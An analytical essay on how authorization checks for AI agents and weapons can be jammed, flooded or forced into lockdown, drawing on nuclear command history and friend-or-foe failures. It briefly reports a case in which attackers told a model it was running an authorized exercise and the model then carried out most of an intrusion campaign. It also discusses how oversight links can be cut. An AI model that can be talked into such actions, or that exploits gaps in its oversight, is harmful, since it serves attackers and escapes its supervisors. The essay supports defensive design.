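# Authorization systems for AI as denial-of-service targets in conflict

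## What an attack on authorization is

Authorization means establishing that an action is permitted before it is carried out. A bank does this before it pays out on a card, and an army does it before it fires a missile. Many designers now want AI systems to do it before they act on the world. The authorization infrastructure is the people, keys, links, servers and records needed to do this, and the authorization check is the step at which the system gets a yes or no. An enemy who wants to misuse such a system has to get past the check, but one who only wants it to stand idle can do something easier and keep the check from finishing. Security engineers call this kind of attack a denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to its rightful users without necessarily taking control of it. Could such an attack paralyze a military force or a government that relies on AI? And what should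 an AI system do when it cannot complete the check?

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The drone is flying where a commander has approved attacks when its datalink drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its sensor data. If we add a rule that the drone must request and receive a signed confirmation from a server at headquarters before it strikes, an enemy can prevent the strike by jamming the link from a truck within range. The enemy doesn't need to damage the drone, tamper with its software or steal a key. A similar attack could work on a civilian AI agent in a payments office that may release money only after a central server has confirmed its permit (a signed, usually time-limited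 statement of what it may do). An enemy could block the payments by flooding the server with junk requests.

Systems are built with this dependence because attackers can manipulate an AI model through what they tell it. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers with links to a state told a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of a campaign against roughly thirty organizations. He concludes that the decision on whether an action is permitted should be made outside the model, at the point of action, where an enemy cannot influence it by argument. That is sound advice against persuasion, but following it creates a separate system that an enemy can jam, flood or bomb.

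### The links in the chain

The chain begins with a person or body that has the right to approve an action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, Arab News reported in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. An enemy can kill such people, isolate their headquarters, or send them so many requests that they cannot tell which ones matter. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a threat analysis for the people who supervise AI systems, flooding the supervisors' computers stops them from seeing what the AI is doing, and if they work remotely, an attack on their network also stops them from intervening.

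Approval then needs a signature, which the approver makes with a signing key. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to mark a message, so that anyone with the matching public key can verify who approved the message and that nobody has altered it since. Destroying the device that holds the key prevents the holder from signing new permits. A credible rumor that the key has leaked may be just as effective, because the owner then has to revoke the key, meaning cancel it before it expires, and permits that depend on it are unusable until someone replaces them.

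An enemy can cut the communication link by jamming it, cutting a cable or wrecking a satellite terminal. The enemy can also attack the verifying server at the far end of the link. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US standards agency's guide to networks in which every connection needs approval, explains that an attacker who blocks the component that gives approval disrupts the organization's work, because its machines cannot connect to each other without it. A hosting company can cause the same disruption by accident, and in the worst case the whole organization stops functioning. In a war, an enemy may also blow up the server. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* describes the large data centers of the Middle East as easy targets for cheap missiles.

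The server needs the correct time and a list of the keys and permits that their owners have revoked. If an attacker pushes the clock forward, valid permits look expired. If an attacker blocks the revocation list, the server can no longer check whether a permit has been revoked. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for checking what AI agents do, handles this by refusing every request until the revocation service comes back.

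The last part of the system is the device that enforces the answer, such as a circuit between the drone's computer and its warhead. An enemy can crash the device or burn it out. Whether the warhead then stays locked depends on how the engineers wired the device.

### Denial, forgery and lockdown

A forger obtains an approval that nobody with authority gave, for instance by stealing a key or corrupting the server. NIST treats subversion of the decision process and disruption of the network as separate threats, and they need different defenses. Forging a modern digital signature without the key requires solving a mathematical problem that no realistic attacker can solve, and *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) bases a scheme for signed robot missions on that assumption. A jammer can block messages without a key, a password or any knowledge of what they contain, so stronger signatures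 do not protect against denial of service.

The two attacks can work together, though. Suppose an attacker holds a stolen key that the owner has already revoked. If the attacker cuts the server off from the revocation list, and the server keeps accepting keys without checking it, the stolen key works again. *Sovereign Execution Broker* gives this as the reason for refusing requests when the list is out of reach. But with that defense, anyone who blocks the list can cause every request to be refused, including the legitimate ones.

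Authorization can also fail with no enemy involved. Forbes BiH's *Hakirana platforma Cloud One Ratnog vazduhoplovstva* reports that on 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded all aircraft for five hours after a telecommunications failure, which officials attributed to a routine system update. Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe* reports that officials identified a likely cause as patches the agency had made to its network in response to problems found by AI.

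In a lockdown, by contrast, the defenders stop the system themselves because they suspect that someone has got in. The US Department of Agriculture went through one in the same month. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, reported that it was unclear who had carried out the intrusion or whether any data had left. According to an internal email quoted in Hindustan Times' *US agriculture department hit by cyber breach*, staff had to reset every database password, which forced them to reset every application, and the resets caused the outages. Employees lost access to systems that track farm loans and aid, and a tool for paying farmers was also affected, a source told ABC News for *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). The advice to affected staff was "proceed with caution and don't do any critical work." From outside,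 a lockdown is hard to tell from an ordinary fault, and one of the department's undersecretaries mentioned only outages that come with updates.

The record on Cloud One, a computing platform that many US Air Force applications share, is less clear. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) broke the news on 27 November. According to Stone and Satter's sources, as relayed in International Business Times UK's *US Air Force Cloud One Reportedly Breached*, software updates were blocked, the transfer of further applications was halted, and some users lost their administrator rights. The block on updates also kept staff from repairing newly disclosed flaws. It is not clear whether the intruders or the defenders removed the administrator rights. An unnamed source told Business Standard's news feed that the breach was a minor nuisance and touched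 no mission-critical system. If that is right, the case shows that suspicion can hamper the upkeep of a military system, but not that it can stop a force.

A lockdown appeals to an enemy because the intrusion need not succeed, only look serious enough for the defenders to shut the system down. Software could make this quicker. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes automatically reducing an agent's authority when the evidence that justified it no longer holds. An enemy who can corrupt that evidence could then trigger the reduction.

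### What a system does when it cannot check

A fail-closed system refuses an action when it cannot complete the authorization check. For example, a fail-closed cash machine gives out no money when it cannot reach the bank. Engineers also speak of failing secure. According to NIST's glossary entry for *fail secure*, the failure leaves the system in a secure state but might still damage something.

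A fail-open system proceeds with the action. A fire door whose magnetic lock releases when the power fails is fail-open, and it should be, so that people can get out. In software, failing open is usually considered a flaw. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes it and attributes it to a wish to keep the product working and to reduce administration and support costs. Which default is less harmful depends on how much harm a wrong refusal or a wrong permission would do, and that can differ enormously between a door, a payment and a missile.

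Many systems need neither extreme and can use a degraded mode, which is a reduced set of permitted actions that designers fix in advance for when the normal check is unavailable. Under Oktenli's proposal, the munition might lose permission to attack but could still navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a designated area. This differs from failing open because someone with authority set the list before the link went down.

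### The arithmetic of a chain

Even without an enemy, a chain is less reliable than its parts. Take the five components that must all work at the moment of the check: the link, the verifying server, the clock, the revocation list and the enforcing device. Suppose that each is available 99.9 percent of the time, which means that each is down for just under nine hours a year. If they fail independently, the availability of the chain is the product of the five:

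0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

The chain is therefore available about 99.5 percent of the time and down for about 44 hours a year. Spread evenly, that would be about seven minutes a day, which most offices could tolerate.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that don't hold in war. One is that failures happen at random times. In a six-hour operation, random failures would disable this chain for a little under two minutes on average. An enemy who can disable a single component at will can time the outage to cover all six hours. Availability over the year would fall only from 99.50 to about 99.43 percent, so a supplier could still meet its contract's availability target after an attack that decided a battle.

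The other assumption is that components fail independently, which matters most for the standard remedy of keeping a spare of everything. With two independent copies of each component, both copies of a given component would be down together only a millionth of the time, and the whole chain would be down for less than three minutes a year. But one jammer can block both radio links, and one software flaw can disable both servers, so a second copy adds almost no protection against a weakness that both share. NIST recommends replicating the approval component in several locations but acknowledges that this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Spares of a different kind, such as a cable alongside a radio link, do make the enemy work harder. How long the enemy must keep up the attack depends instead on how much time is left on the last valid permit.

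### Two opposed worries

One worry is that an enemy could stop a force by cutting it off from the system that authorizes its actions. Sharma (2026) presents a fail-closed design for AI agents in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* and acknowledges that an attacker who can sustain a network cut can force all the agents in the affected area to halt. Oktenli raises the military form of this objection, that an enemy who knows jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence has gone bad "converts uncertainty into permission." This is a good argument against failing open, but it does less to answer the objection. A munition that may navigate and observe but not attack leaves the target standing, and if the whole force consists of such munitions, the sanctuary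 lasts as long as the jamming does.

The opposite worry is that a force will act unchecked when it cannot request authorization. Oktenli argues in a Modern War Institute essay that if a system acts by default while a human merely supervises, any action it finishes before the human can intervene was in practice taken without authority. He wants high-stakes actions to wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorization arrives. An enemy who cuts the link would then stop the action. If the system instead proceeded by default, cutting the link would leave a weapon unsupervised, and it might hit the wrong people or start a fight that nobody ordered.

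As far as the public record shows, neither worry has been tested on AI systems in war. A search of news reports up to late November 2026 found no documented wartime attack on an AI system's authorization check. Such attacks may still have happened, since a military that lost its drones this way would have good reason to keep quiet. The closest material concerns the infrastructure around the check. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that adversaries will attack the networks, data centers and undersea cables behind military AI, as well as its data. For AI agents themselves, published designs include rules for handling failures, but the tests have mostly been small.

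The cases with a real history are older ones, in which command links, keys, access lists and permission services failed or someone cut them off. They are analogies for AI, and some parts apply better than others. The older record is a fair guide to how easily an enemy can break the chain, because a jammer blocks a radio link whatever the link carries. It is a poorer guide to what happens next, because the older chains had people at the end of them. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol and declined to report a confirmed strike. Shajari cautions that organizations cannot assume an AI agent will recognize an exceptional situation and hold back as a trusted employee might. If the rule is to refuse, a locked circuit also won't seek permission from someone else, as a person could.

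## Nuclear weapons: locks, lost links and authority given in advance

Nuclear planners have worked on this problem since the 1950s. A government that owns nuclear weapons wants them always to work when its leader orders their use and never to work otherwise, even if there is an accident or a rogue officer or thief tries to set them off. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these two demands the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* starts from the same demands.

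Two soldiers guarding a bomb with no lock can use it as soon as a proper order reaches them by any route, even a motorcycle courier. They can also use it without an order if they both decide to. If the bomb has a coded lock and the code is kept at headquarters, the soldiers can't start a nuclear war by themselves, but they also can't obey an order to fight one if an enemy destroys headquarters or jams the radio. The lock is fail-closed, meaning that the bomb stays unusable if the code doesn't arrive. It makes unauthorized use harder by adding a step that authorized use also depends on.

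For much of the Cold War the US military leaned toward "always." Bruce Blair (2014), a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer, wrote in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents that the perceived need for usable weapons overrode concern for their safety. An episode from the Cuban missile crisis fits that judgment. According to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base were rushing their first Minuteman missile into service on 26 October 1962. The launch equipment was usually stored separately, but they had no armed guards to escort it, so they put it and the codes in the silo with the missile, where one person could have launched it.

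### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. According to War on the Rocks, it keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, and its main purpose is to protect weapons in transit and storage. In the early 1960s, many American weapons sat on the airfields of European allies, whose pilots would have flown them to their targets, and a few American guards were the main barrier to misuse. President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160 in June 1962, ordering the locks for weapons assigned to NATO. The Cuban missile crisis that October strengthened the case for the locks because, as the nuclear history blog Restricted Data notes, it raised the possibility that a misunderstanding low in the ranks could escalate.

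Who holds the code determines how much such a lock relies on communications. If the unit keeps the code in its own safe, nobody has to send it, but the lock then stops only thieves and allied troops, not the unit itself. If only a higher headquarters has the code, it must send the code to every scattered unit in the middle of a war.

The way headquarters sends the code also matters. Suppose that a launch order has a 90 percent chance of getting through. If the code has to come separately, over another link with the same odds, the unit receives both only 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If headquarters puts the code inside the order, the figure stays at 90 percent, because any unit that receives the order also has the code. The lock then barely reduces the chance that the unit can carry out the order, as long as somebody who knows the code is alive and able to transmit. If those people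 are dead, a surviving officer without the code cannot use the weapon, however clear the need.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that the locks on Minuteman, the US Air Force's largest missile force, gave no protection for fifteen years because every crew knew the unlock code. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept the code at 00000000 until 1977. Minuteman first came on line during the Cuban missile crisis and grew to 1,000 missiles under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Blair recounted asking McNamara what he had believed at the time about the locks.

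After the press reported the story, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the manuals. One in force in June 1973 shows the panel that unlocked the missiles, with all eight thumbwheels at zero, and describes this as their setting "under normal conditions." Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for dialing in another code. A crew member turned a switch 45 degrees, and the panel transmitted whatever the wheels showed. This weakens a possible Air Force reply that the zeros were only the peacetime setting and that a real code would follow in war. The step for inserting a code first appears in a checklist of March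 1978.

His best evidence is SAC's declassified history for 1977. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Those crews would be on duty more often, so SAC wanted to let one of the two members sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-man rule, under which two qualified people watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. To compensate, SAC removed the unlock code from the launch control centers and installed panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

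The crews had therefore held the code until then, so it could not have stopped them, whether it was eight zeros or eight random digits. The Air Force's denial doesn't change that. Blair's account of the zeros is also more convincing, since the checklist and the picture match what he remembered from his own service. He says the document the Air Force prepared for Congress showed the newer panel without mentioning the change.

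Until 1977, the rules required a Minuteman crew to have a valid order before launching, but the crew didn't need a code from outside. Since then, a crew that receives no message can't launch, which gives an enemy a reason to block the message. The current arrangement is similar. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes to the president and the missile crews.

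### Four minutes in November 1961

The first well-documented loss of a nuclear command link happened on 24 November 1961, and Fryklund (1962) described it in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star the following spring. At about five in the morning, lights on a board at SAC headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble at the early-warning radars that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. SAC's officers tried to check with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado Springs that received the radar data, but those lines were dead too. An enemy planning a surprise attack would logically destroy the radars first, and the missiles could land within fifteen minutes of crossing the Arctic.

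Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, picked up the red telephone to his bases and ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway with its hydrogen bombs on board. The lines came back after just over four minutes. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order, half of its bomber force was ready to take off. Power then returned the bombers to routine alert.

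SAC had duplicate circuits, which in theory made this outage impossible. The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official account of the radar network, describes how engineers kept the circuits apart. From the radar at Thule in Greenland, one route ran through 1,950 miles of undersea cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, then continued over commercial circuits. Both ended at Colorado Springs, and the data went on from there to Omaha. The lines still ran together at one point, and the trouble occurred there.

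Accounts differ on what broke. Phillips blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames an AT&T switch, and adds that the company had assured the government that the circuits were redundant when they were not. A blog, Disaster-Wise (2014), blames a telephone technician. Fryklund's Pentagon sources wouldn't disclose the exact cause. For an enemy's purposes the disagreement hardly matters, because all three explanations put the fault at a single place in Colorado, and a saboteur who knew of it could have had the same effect with one small bomb. (Phillips also lists the radar at Fylingdales in England among those cut off. It did not begin operating until 1963.)

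A different kind of backup, a B-52 circling near Thule, did work. Its crew reached the station by radio and reported that no attack had taken place. Fryklund doesn't mention this aircraft and credits the all-clear to the restored lines, but both may have helped.

While SAC couldn't check, it took only steps that it could reverse. Fryklund explains that even if Power had ordered the bombers into the air, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed, a decision the president would have had to make. An enemy who could block that second order could therefore have turned the bombers around.

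But Power treated silence on a different link as a sign of attack, so the outage immediately made SAC more ready to fight. An enemy who cuts a nuclear force's warning lines hoping to stop it from acting may instead raise its readiness.

The procedure's safety is harder to judge. Fryklund's story suited a command that was proud of its performance. Phillips reports a more worrying recollection from a reader who had been a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base. He remembered the order arriving there at the highest level of alert, which meant that bombers were to fly straight to their targets without waiting for another order. He also remembered a correction arriving before any took off. This is one man's memory, and it conflicts with Fryklund's account, in which the order was to taxi. If he is right, the safeguard depended on a second message arriving in time.

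### Forty-five minutes in Wyoming

Just before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force. According to the Pentagon's account, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), the outage lasted nearly 45 minutes and happened because a launch control center "didn't wait to take its turn." The centers transmit in assigned time slots, and one was using the wrong slot, so its signals interfered with the base's own communications.

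According to Air Force records reviewed for VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, the fault came from a circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier and that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch. The Air Force had lost contact with a squadron's missiles in the same way in June and August 1998. This time, a single card cut off the crews on the ground from every missile in the squadron. An undated article on the base's website quotes the claim that the weapon system has "no single points of failure," which is true only if the backup aircraft are counted.

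The crews isolated the fault and restored the system. Security teams with television cameras went to all 50 silos, which took several hours. According to the Associated Press report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, officials said that an airborne launch control center could have taken over on the president's orders, and the Air Force insisted that it never lost the ability to launch. This alternative did exist, since the Navy's E-6 aircraft carry a control system for Minuteman. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes the aircraft as a link meant to survive an attack. But according to a report relayed in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), an aircraft was by then the only means of controlling the missiles, and the intrusion alarms at the silos were off.

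"Always" thus held up fairly well, and Blair was more worried about "never." In *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, he pointed out that the underground centers had also lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorized launch attempt. The link carries vetoes as well as permissions. He later wrote, in an article that survives as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), that the missiles respond to a short stream of computer code regardless of its source. An intruder would still have needed the right code to fire a missile during those 45 minutes. But a design that fails closed for its own crews, who can't launch without a code, can fail open for an intruder who has one, because nobody can intervene.

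President Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. Blair wrote that investigators found internet connections at the silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the resulting report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean." The report is classified, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If Blair is right, an enemy could have disabled the missiles without attacking the authorization system.

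### Killing the authorizer

Both outages were accidental and short. An enemy at war could cause a permanent one by killing the people who give the orders and their staffs, and destroying their transmitters. Strategists call this decapitation. In "Nuclear Decapitation," a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy*, John Steinbruner estimated that fewer than a hundred well-aimed warheads could damage US command centers and communications so badly that nobody could coordinate the surviving forces. Most of the debate was about protecting the thousands of American warheads. Steinbruner thought the vulnerability of command was more dangerous because it gave both sides a reason to strike first. The attacker might escape organized retaliation, and a side that waited might lose the ability to retaliate.

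Paul Bracken, by contrast, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that in a severe crisis leaders would spread the practical ability to fire among many commands. The president would then serve less as the trigger than as a safety catch on other triggers, and killing the president would free those commands to fire.

Decapitation can paralyze a force or leave it free to act on its own, depending on what subordinates can do when nobody above them responds. Governments settle this in advance, and they have done so in three main ways.

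President Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in case they couldn't reach him, a practice known as pre-delegation. He approved guidelines in May 1957, and detailed instructions followed in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the instructions with some passages still blacked out. They allowed the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others, to use nuclear weapons against a major attack on the United States or on large American forces abroad when they had no time or no means to consult higher authority. The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or his successor.

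The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* let the commander use his advance authority only if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs was impossible. Under such a rule, an outage like the one in 1961 would not by itself release any weapons. The matching *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to warn crewed forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. An early draft, summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited any use to the weapons and military targets that were necessary.

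Eisenhower accepted the risk that a general who was cut off and badly informed might start a nuclear war by mistake. The risk was greatest in Europe, because the instructions didn't clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander there could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower thought that giving such authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out." He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. But he trusted those commanders and doubted that the Soviets would choose their own destruction.

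Coded locks complicate pre-delegation, because a commander who has authority but no code can't use a locked weapon. Pre-delegation works for locked weapons only if someone also hands out the codes, and then the lock no longer restrains the commander. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Kennedy, who ordered the locks, apparently kept Eisenhower's pre-delegation instructions, as did Johnson. Unnamed sources told the paper in 1998 that some elements of pre-delegation still existed.

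**Submarines without an outside code.** A missile submarine on patrol stays hidden underwater, where most radio signals can't reach it. The shore transmitters that can get through are few, large and easy to target. Until the 1990s the US Navy therefore did without locks that needed a code from shore. Crews were forbidden to launch without a valid order, and launching took several people acting together, but no physical lock would have stopped a crew that agreed to disobey. The Navy accepted the risk of a mutinous or deluded crew so that the loss of a transmitter could not disarm the submarine. That risk was more reasonable at sea than on an allied airfield, because outsiders were unlikely to steal a missile from a submarine.

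In the 1990s the Navy moved closer to the Minuteman arrangement, with a code that arrives in the launch order. Forged orders were also becoming a worry. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered that hackers might have been able to seize the transmitter in Maine that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic, according to an excerpt from Blair in Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017). The Navy radically redesigned its procedures for accepting an order. If the new procedures depend on another message from outside, an enemy could try to block that message as well.

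British missile submarines can also launch without receiving a code, but the prime minister leaves their commanders instructions in advance. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for the safe on each submarine. The commander may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding back, joining an ally's forces and leaving the choice to the commander.

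These letters of last resort address the threat of decapitation, because killing the prime minister doesn't cancel the instruction. In return, Britain accepts that its last order may have been written years earlier by someone who knew nothing about the war in question, and that a commander might wrongly conclude that the government is gone. A long radio silence is part of the evidence for that conclusion, and an enemy or bad luck can cause one even while the government survives.

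The Soviet Union built **Perimeter**, a system that could pass on a launch order after the country's leaders had died. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with people who worked on it, especially those in David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. By Hoffman's account, Perimeter went into service in 1985. In a crisis, the leadership would first have to activate it. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for sensor readings that indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If both occurred, the crew was to launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, so cutting the cables on the ground would not prevent retaliation.

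Hoffman reports that Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic, crewless version and rejected it. The case for the version they built is stronger than its reputation suggests. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and fears being killed before he can retaliate is under pressure to fire at once. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. That would have been useful on a night like Petrov's in 1983, when the warning was false.

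Perimeter accepts the risk of a launch on mistaken evidence. A nuclear accident or a single stray warhead, combined with a communications breakdown during a crisis, could satisfy all the conditions for launch. The 1961 outage showed that links can fail together even after their owners have declared it impossible. The remaining safeguard would be a few officers underground, unable to consult anyone. Perimeter could also fail to retaliate if a surprise attack killed the leaders before they activated it. The Soviet government kept the system secret, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent, because an American planner who had never heard of it could still believe that decapitation would work.

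## Friend-or-foe codes: when a missing reply counts as hostile

Perimeter's crew was to treat a loss of contact with the leadership as one sign that the leaders were dead. Air defense crews face a smaller version of that judgment whenever an aircraft on their radar fails to answer a coded question. They may have a minute to decide whether it is hostile, and a mistake either kills their own pilots or lets a missile through.

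The question of when a missing reply counts as hostile comes from identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. An interrogator on a ground station, ship or fighter sends a coded radio challenge to an aircraft. If the aircraft's transponder holds the right code, it replies automatically, and the operator's screen shows the aircraft as friendly. The exchange can run in several modes at once. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code that an enemy could copy, while Mode 4 encrypts the exchange so that an enemy without the key can't produce a valid reply.

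A valid Mode 4 reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not show whether it is hostile. The aircraft may be hostile, civilian, or a friendly one with a failed transponder or the wrong codes. The interrogator may also be broken.

Commanders have to decide how to treat an aircraft that doesn't reply, just as the designers of an uncrewed weapon must decide what it does when it loses its operator's signal. One possible rule is to shoot only at what other evidence shows to be hostile, which lets a silent aircraft through if there is no such evidence. Another is to shoot at anything that hasn't shown itself to be friendly.

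The terms fail-open and fail-closed can mislead here, because the action that needs permission could be either the crew's shot or the aircraft's flight through defended airspace. If it is the shot, firing at a silent aircraft is failing open, since the crew fires without knowing what the target is. If it is the flight, the same shot is failing closed, since the crew refuses passage to an aircraft that hasn't identified itself. An engineer told to make the system fail-closed could therefore build one that fires on silent aircraft or one that holds fire.

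### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

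The battery's computer classified radar tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. When the Tornado began its descent, its profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The battery interrogated the track and got no reply.

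The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let them fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defense. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working the whole time, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to get. The limited contact also kept the crew from seeing the wider airspace picture, which would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

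The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the system off. Procedures existed for an aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

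The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. It counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but their importance is less certain. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado couldn't have replied in Mode 1 either.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot crew had followed their self-defense rules. The board criticized those rules as not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified as a missile. The commander who reviewed the findings wanted every aircraft to complete a challenge and reply with a controller after takeoff. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With either measure, the Tornado's crew might have learned of the fault in time to act on it.

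### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

On 25 March, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, and the F-16 fired on the battery's radar, according to FlightGlobal. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit the F/A-18C of US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White as he returned to his carrier, and The Register (2004) reported that he died instantly.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It reported that one of the two lost aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so White's jet must have been the latter. The classifications partly answer the physicist Theodore Postol, who argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any airplane because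 the Iraqi air force was grounded. Patriot crews had no orders to defend against aircraft. They fired at what their screens showed as missiles, which don't carry transponders.

In its public summary, the panel doesn't say whether White's transponder replied, and it warns that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. His death is therefore weaker evidence of the danger of a missing reply than the Tornado's loss. But the panel did conclude that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly.

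Even a reliable system would have produced many silent friends. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the thirty days of the war, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose that IFF failed on one friendly sortie in a hundred. About 410 friendly flights would have been silent, so if a crew knew only that a track was silent, the chance that it was hostile would be 9 in 419, or about 2 percent. If IFF failed on only one sortie in a thousand, the chance would be 9 in 50, or 18 percent. (A real crew also has speed, height and direction to go on, which normally separate an aircraft from a ballistic missile.)

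Whether to shoot also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a silent track is hostile, *F* the harm from shooting down a friend, and *M* the harm from letting a missile through. Shooting does less harm on average only if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missile that gets through does ten times as much harm as shooting down a friend, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. On these figures, a crew should shoot at a silent track if IFF fails once in a thousand flights and hold fire if it fails once in a hundred. The better default depends on how well IFF is working at that moment, which the crew may not know.

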